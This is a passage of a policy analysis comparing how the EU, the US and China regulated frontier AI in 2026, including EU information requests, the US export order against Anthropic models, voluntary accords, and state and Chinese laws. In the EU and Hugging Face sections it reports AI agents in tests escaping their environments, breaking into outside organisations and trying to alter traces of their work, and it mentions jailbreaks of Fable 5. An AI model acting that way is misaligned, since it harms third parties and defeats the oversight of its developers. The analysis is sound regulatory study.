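A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3 per cent, or €600 million, which equals about 11 days of sales. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3 per cent is €3 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is 15 per cent of its annual sales. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

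The maximum fine is based on worldwide turnover, so a company cannot lower it by selling little in Europe. If the larger developer made a tenth of its sales in the EU, a €600 million fine would equal 30 per cent of its European turnover. It could avoid future duties by leaving the EU, but it would lose €2 billion in sales a year. The Commission has also shown that it will fine large technology companies. In July 2026 it imposed penalties totalling €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

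### What the Commission did between August and December 2026

The first cases arose before the powers took effect. In July, before making the incidents public, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations.

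The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers; Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues.

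The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that refuses to answer one can face a fine. They rest on Article 91 of the Act, which is separate from the article on simple requests about AI systems, such as chatbots built on a model. Mondaq explains that a provider may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's attacks. The two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first round of requests had covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Suleyman now uses "containment" in this narrow engineering sense.

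In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk).

By early December, no fine, restriction or recall of a general-purpose model had followed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By contrast, an American order had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, before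 the Commission could have ordered anything.

### Training and internal use outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any company in the world that places a model on the EU market. How far it governs what that company does in its home country depends on the activity.

| What a developer outside the EU does | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model above 10^25 FLOP to sell in the EU | Yes, at least the duty to notify |
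| Tests the model before release | Disputed |
| Runs new tests on a model already on sale in the EU | Probably |
| Uses an unreleased model for its own work | Disputed |
| Trains and uses a model only outside the EU | Almost certainly not |

The dispute over testing comes from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers who spoke to the press in October argued that this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's authority.

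The Commission has at least two replies. First, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the exemption covers only the period before release. One of the OpenAI models was Sol, then the company's flagship, according to The Next Web. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it could hardly claim the model was still awaiting release.

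Neither argument is certain to win. The first depends on reading a duty on providers broadly enough to narrow an explicit exemption, and companies would probably challenge that in court. The second would not help with an unreleased model that escapes, which may be more dangerous than a released one because its developer knows less about it.

A developer can use an unreleased model internally for months to write its software or run its experiments. On one reading of the Act, this does not count as placing the model on the market. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, finds that reading unpersuasive. It argues that a developer normally builds the model into a working system before its employees use it, and that under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, the model then counts as being on the market. Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal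 processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover systemic-risk models.

This argument is good for a model used in the EU but much weaker for one that a company runs only in California, because "the market" in the Act means the EU market. A developer could keep its best model out of the EU, sell Europeans a less capable one, and meet every duty that applies to the model it sells there.

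The EU still has indirect influence over what happens abroad. A company can give Europeans a different product from Americans, but it cannot easily protect the same weights to a European standard in one data centre and a lower standard in another, since a thief needs only one copy. So better security or testing that a developer adopts for the EU would often protect people elsewhere. An order to withdraw a model has less effect abroad. It would end sales in Europe but leave the model running in other countries, and it could not retrieve an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

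### Overreach, weakness and the 2026 delays

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Europe is vulnerable to retaliation because it depends heavily on American software and cloud services and on imported chips. If the Commission used its strongest power and withdrew a leading model, it would also hurt the European businesses that use the model.

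A related complaint is that the Act requires too much of companies before they know how to comply. The EU responded in July 2026 with the Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules until 2 August 2028. The Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

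The Omnibus postponed controls on how hospitals, employers and others use AI, but not the duties on frontier models or the Commission's powers over their providers. It therefore weakened protection at the last of the five points of control and left the other four unchanged. It also added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

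Other critics think the EU is doing too little. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Critics also have some disagreements about priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned the Commission against neglecting other risks by devoting all its enforcement resources to cybersecurity and loss of control.

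The record supports the charge of weakness more than the charge of overreach. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had asked frontier developers questions but had not ordered any of them to change a model, and it was still building the means to check their answers. That is a short time to gather evidence that can survive a court challenge, but it is also half of the longest estimate of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Companies bore the cost of preparing documents and answering requests, and European customers may have lost some products or received them late. These burdens are far smaller than the penalties that critics in Washington fear.

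## The United States: an emergency order, voluntary federal rules and binding state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but in June 2026, before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, the US government used export law to force a company to take two frontier models off the market. It reversed the decision within three weeks. The federal rules written specifically for frontier AI are voluntary. US states have set the binding ones, and federal policymakers have argued for more than a year over whether to override them.

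### The order of 12 June

Anthropic first released its Mythos model to a small group of companies and agencies in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted these partners to repair their systems before others had such a tool. On 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5. Fable 5 used the same underlying model but passed risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

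At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties. A law-firm briefing, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

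Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so late that evening it disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June the department lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every organisation on the list was American. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July.

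The Commerce Department normally controls an item by publishing a rule that lists it. Here it sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transfers and takes effect at once. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on is-informed letters, from a part of the export rules on foreign military-intelligence services.

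It is unclear whether either authority covers ordinary use of a model. American export law has long covered software and technical data, and treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a person who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether the provider has exported anything in that case. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented.

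Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The withdrawal left the legal questions open, much as the government's retreat on encryption had in Daniel Bernstein's case.

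### Competing accounts of the trigger

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

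Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and it relied on monitoring to catch such attacks quickly. It argued that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

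The Stimson Center says Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak in Fable on 12 June. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) instead describes a report from another company about Mythos, and adds that a security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

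Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a first for an American company, and the two were still in court. A week before the order, a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. The Stimson Center warns that a government can use export controls and model reviews to discipline a company as well as to protect the public. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and OpenAI's case complicates it. Later in June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

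### A quick shutdown, at a price

The order worked quickly because both models were closed, so one company subject to American law could cut off every user. The same order would not have worked on an open-weight model.

The order was also blunt. Officials wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but by Anthropic's account the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those who lost access included security teams in allied countries who used the models to repair software. A narrower order would have required Anthropic to check each user's nationality, which would have taken time to set up and made users hand over identity documents, in some cases for the first time.

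The shutdown gained little time. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the leading closed ones by six to nine months. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, which is 7 to 10 per cent of that lag. That may be long enough to fix one jailbreak, but the government had not published any test that Fable 5 had failed in June, so outsiders could not check whether it passed one in July.

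The best argument for the order is that nobody can recall a dangerous capability once it has spread. Hoefer calls this the capability-based approach, in which officials restrict a model because it can do something sensitive, even if other models can do it too. In what he calls an incremental-risk approach, they first ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence took the incremental-risk approach, and a group of cybersecurity experts who asked the government to reverse its decision seemed to take a similar view.

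The capability-based argument can justify a short halt while experts examine a warning. It is a poor basis for lasting policy, because nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Hoefer notes that it is still easier to administer than an approach based on incremental risk, which requires current knowledge of models worldwide. The government has some of that expertise in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main laboratories. But no published standard connects the center's findings to a restriction.

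Chatham House criticizes the order, arguing that restricting a model around its release does not slow development and that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence allies would need in a shared emergency. The Stimson Center, another critic, would rather the government spent money on repairing software faster, and points out that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

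Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, accept that a model like Mythos could help a hostile actor attack banks or infrastructure if its safeguards failed. They still think foreign customers learned from the order that they can lose access to American AI overnight. They cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and they say the timing was no coincidence. But training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can explain at most when Z.ai released it and how the company promoted it. They are also too quick to conclude that the ban locked most laboratory engineers out of their own models. Their figure, up to 70 per cent of technical staff, counts people born abroad, many of whom may be American citizens.

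The damage to allies' trust is easier to see. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days. The first exemption then went only to American organisations. G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and the rest.

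### Voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for powerful models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The framework works in four steps.

1. Government agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities.
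2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and a developer can ask whether its model qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The two sides choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

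The 30 days in the order run before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the government can see the model earlier than it could if they ran before public release, as several commentators describe. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

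The framework has two limits. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. And because the tests are classified, outside researchers cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. The tests are secret for a good reason, since a published test of hacking ability could itself help attackers or let developers train their models to pass.

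Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models, but another clause preserves all the authority that agencies already had, including under export law. The Commerce Department's demand for a licence ten days later was therefore legally compatible with Section 3(c). A developer could cooperate fully with the voluntary tests and still receive an emergency order. Anthropic says that it worked with the government for weeks before releasing Fable 5, and that testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

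The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share the software flaws that AI systems find and decide which to repair first. The clearinghouse does not depend on restricting anyone, but it can use the extra time that a restriction provides. Participation is again voluntary.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

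- technical and operational controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. This applies to models still in training as well as those already released. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves in regular meetings.

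Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but no court can enforce it. Several other technology company heads attended the ceremony without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, where Suleyman runs the AI division. The text allows for its measures to become law later. If a signatory breaks its public promise before then, legislators will at least have an argument for making it compulsory.

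### California, New York and Illinois

Some of the duties in the accord were already compulsory in California under its frontier AI law, SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and amended it to bring it closer to California's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold |
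| Main duties | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; report on new models at release; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety plan; disclose information to a new state office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

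The Illinois legislature passed a third law, SB 315, in May 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser classify it, like California's, as a law that requires developers to report incidents.

California has an advantage over Brussels because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its courts can reach the people who train the models, and its whistleblower rules protect the employees who are likely to notice a problem first. But SB 53 mostly requires a company to write down how it will manage extreme risks, follow that plan, and report serious incidents to the authorities. It does not let officials block a launch.

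The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while the maximum fine under the European AI Act would equal about 11 days of its revenue. A US state can count several violations separately, so the total could be higher. Even so, the fear of a lawsuit, or of an employee showing that the company ignored its own published plan, probably does more than the fine to make companies comply.

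The compute threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one, which spares smaller companies the paperwork but leaves more models outside the rules. Because of the revenue condition, a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could also train a very capable model and avoid the heavier duties.

### The Hugging Face breach and rules that begin at release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test, so the damage occurred without a new product launch. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) says that a person who did the same might have committed several white-collar felonies, while politicians largely treated this case as a mistake to learn from.

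The main federal measures offered little protection. Executive Order 14409 lets the government look at a model before trusted partners receive it, but sets no conditions for a laboratory's own tests. The June order restricted who could use two Anthropic models. One of the models in the breach was Sol, part of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The government had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit that family's release weeks earlier, but limiting outside customers could not prevent a failure inside the company.

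Criminal law also fits poorly. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. But the federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and a company whose agents left a test environment against its wishes can argue that nobody intended the intrusion.

California's law comes closer, because it requires developers' risk plans to cover internal use of their models. Large developers must also regularly send the authorities summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe, so a break-in that only exposes data would not qualify under them. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and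 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents tried to alter the traces of their work, so OpenAI's lawyers and the attorney general could reasonably disagree about whether this category applied.

A rule suited to this kind of failure would have to apply from when a developer first gives a model tools and a network connection. It could require developers to use secure test environments and promptly report any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt. The September accord contains similar requests but provides no power to punish a company that ignores them.

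### Whether federal law should override US states

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces the law of a US state on the same subject. Congress can do this by passing a statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous.

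Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he makes the same objection to a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal scheme. He is right that none of these measures is a statute.

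Political pressure can still influence state legislation without legal force. In February 2026 the White House called a frontier AI bill in Utah "unfixable", even though a Republican, Doug Fiefia, wrote it. The bill had passed a committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, but a legislature considering a new law has to take it into account.

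The industry mainly complains about cost. US state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. It estimates that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

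At a debate in December, the group's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example. Some laws require companies to verify a user's age, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also worried about small firms leaving US states where compliance is too difficult. These are real problems for companies that offer chatbots or social media. They are much weaker reasons to override the frontier laws, which resemble each other and place their main duties on a few very large companies.

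Fiefia accepts part of the case for a national law. He wants US states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders. He opposes a long freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### The bills in Congress

That freeze comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have stopped US states from regulating how companies build AI, while letting them regulate its use. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have received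 $300 million over three years.

The daily fine is the biggest difference from California's law. A violation that lasted 100 days could cost a company $100 million, enough to matter even to a large developer. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and 203 legislators from 42 US states signed a letter against the freeze.

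The sponsors then divided the draft into smaller bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that eleven had passed the House Science Committee but none had reached a vote of the full House. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, around the time the Hugging Face breach became news. It would require developers that train models above 10^26 operations to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. These duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

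As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop US states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that US states could keep more protective laws and the Act would override only weaker ones. In the Senate, a draft that Marsha Blackburn released in March would override US state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

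A federal floor would leave California free to respond when a new danger appears. It would also keep some of the differences between state laws that the industry wants to remove, and courts would have to decide which of two different laws protects people more. For example, a 72-hour deadline for a narrow class of incidents is not obviously stronger than a 15-day deadline for a wide one.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. By 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would extend federal oversight to development inside a laboratory, before any model is released.

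The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the next Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers after the November elections, but they will still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They will need many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto by a president who has preferred voluntary agreements.

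## China: approval before release, and models anyone can download

China had regulated AI before release for three years when the US Congress was debating rules that would do the same. A company there needs clearance from a regulator before it opens an AI chatbot to the public. But this clearance mainly concerns what a chatbot tells people in China, and Chinese companies also publish the strongest models that anyone can download. The government did not propose controls on the models themselves until October 2026.

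### Clearance for public services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies and leads their enforcement. The measures apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal tools.

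Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could. The company tests its own model and submits the evidence to officials. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, most of them forms of forbidden content, discrimination or infringement of people's rights. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

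Clearance can be quick. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, notes that Baidu released its Ernie Bot 16 days after the measures took effect, and that 346 services had filed by April 2025. He considers the procedure intrusive but says companies can plan for it because the requirements are public. American developers had no such public requirements to help them plan for the emergency order of June 2026.

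Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material with both a notice that people can see or hear and a metadata marker that platforms can detect. The CAC enforces this with the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, followed on 15 July 2026, again with the CAC in the lead. Its December 2025 draft would have required providers to tell users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have a staff member take over if a user spoke of suicide.

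A company that breaks the 2023 measures faces penalties under older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The largest fine, for serious misuse of personal information, is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order the company to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked. The CAC reported in June 2025 that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse.

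### Dangerous abilities and the military track

None of these rules requires officials to determine whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. The 2024 standard directs companies to pay attention to models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and biological weapons, but it sets no tests for these risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers under human authority, but companies do not have to follow it.

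In July 2026 a contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* wrote that the government did not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities. He added that developers do talk informally with regulators, so officials may learn of a dangerous model without any public sign.

Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend the security assessment from content to capabilities without a new legal theory. That is plausible for a chatbot, but the assessment begins when a company opens a service to the Chinese public, and a lab can upload a model's weights without opening a service. Testing for cyber-attack skills also requires different staff than testing for forbidden content. Another ChinaTalk contributor points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race.

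The 2023 measures partly support Suleyman's claim that China combines a regulated civilian track with a freewheeling military one. They cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to an army that uses a model internally. The European AI Act also exempts military systems.

Suleyman's stronger claim, that nothing meaningful restrains Chinese military AI, relies on the word of unnamed Western defence and policy insiders. China called for restraint in military AI in a 2021 paper to the United Nations, but in 2024 it declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul. Any orders that bind the Chinese armed forces are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot confirm or refute the claim. China's civilian regulation is also looser than he suggests, because it has barely covered published model weights, which any army can download.

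### The export proposal of October 2026

Some observers took a July 2026 speech by China's leader, Xi Jinping, as a promise to keep models open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. Xi put openness first among four points, but the second was that AI must stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. That month, commerce officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models.

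On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover AI tools that generate malicious code, if they meet set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Some tools for finding software flaws would need an export licence. These are the first proposed Chinese controls to deal directly with dangerous cyber abilities, but they would not restrict use inside China.

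A licence would also be necessary for the weights, source code and architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- the developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model is thought to have passed the first threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates of about 2 × 10^25 operations for the largest, which is a fifth of the Chinese threshold but twice the European one. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, pass the second threshold. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and many build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each task and so need relatively little computation for their size.

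Size is an awkward trigger because developers choose how large their models are. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, the size threshold would miss a model that performs like much larger ones, though the top-ten condition might catch it. That condition is vague, since the draft names no ranking body and a high place on a single measure could be enough. The size threshold will cover more models as they grow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion weights.

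For a model above a threshold, the legal treatment would depend on how it reaches a foreign user.

| Route to the foreign user | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| The Chinese company runs the model and sells access through an app, a website or a software connection | No licence |
| The company installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The company installs it on other infrastructure abroad | Licence |
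| The company publishes new weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The weights are already public | No licence |

The American order of June did the reverse by restricting foreigners' use of a company's service, which China's proposal would leave free.

An automatic licence would be a light check. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that companies could go ahead with qualifying exports once they had registered them. The automatic route is open only to restricted technologies, so a company could not use it to publish a banned hacking tool. But the exemption for public material applies to every AI entry on the list, including the banned ones. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final.

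Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal on 3 December, so publishing weights did not yet need a licence. But a duty to register took effect immediately on 16 October. It applies when a company sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The Chinese law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights as an example.

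The announcement does not list free publication separately, but companies seem to treat it as covered. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that companies can continue their commercial work "as usual".

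Some developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The proposed export ban is probably one cause among several. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the ban was proposed. A company can also earn more from a model that customers cannot download.

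### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in the meantime. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

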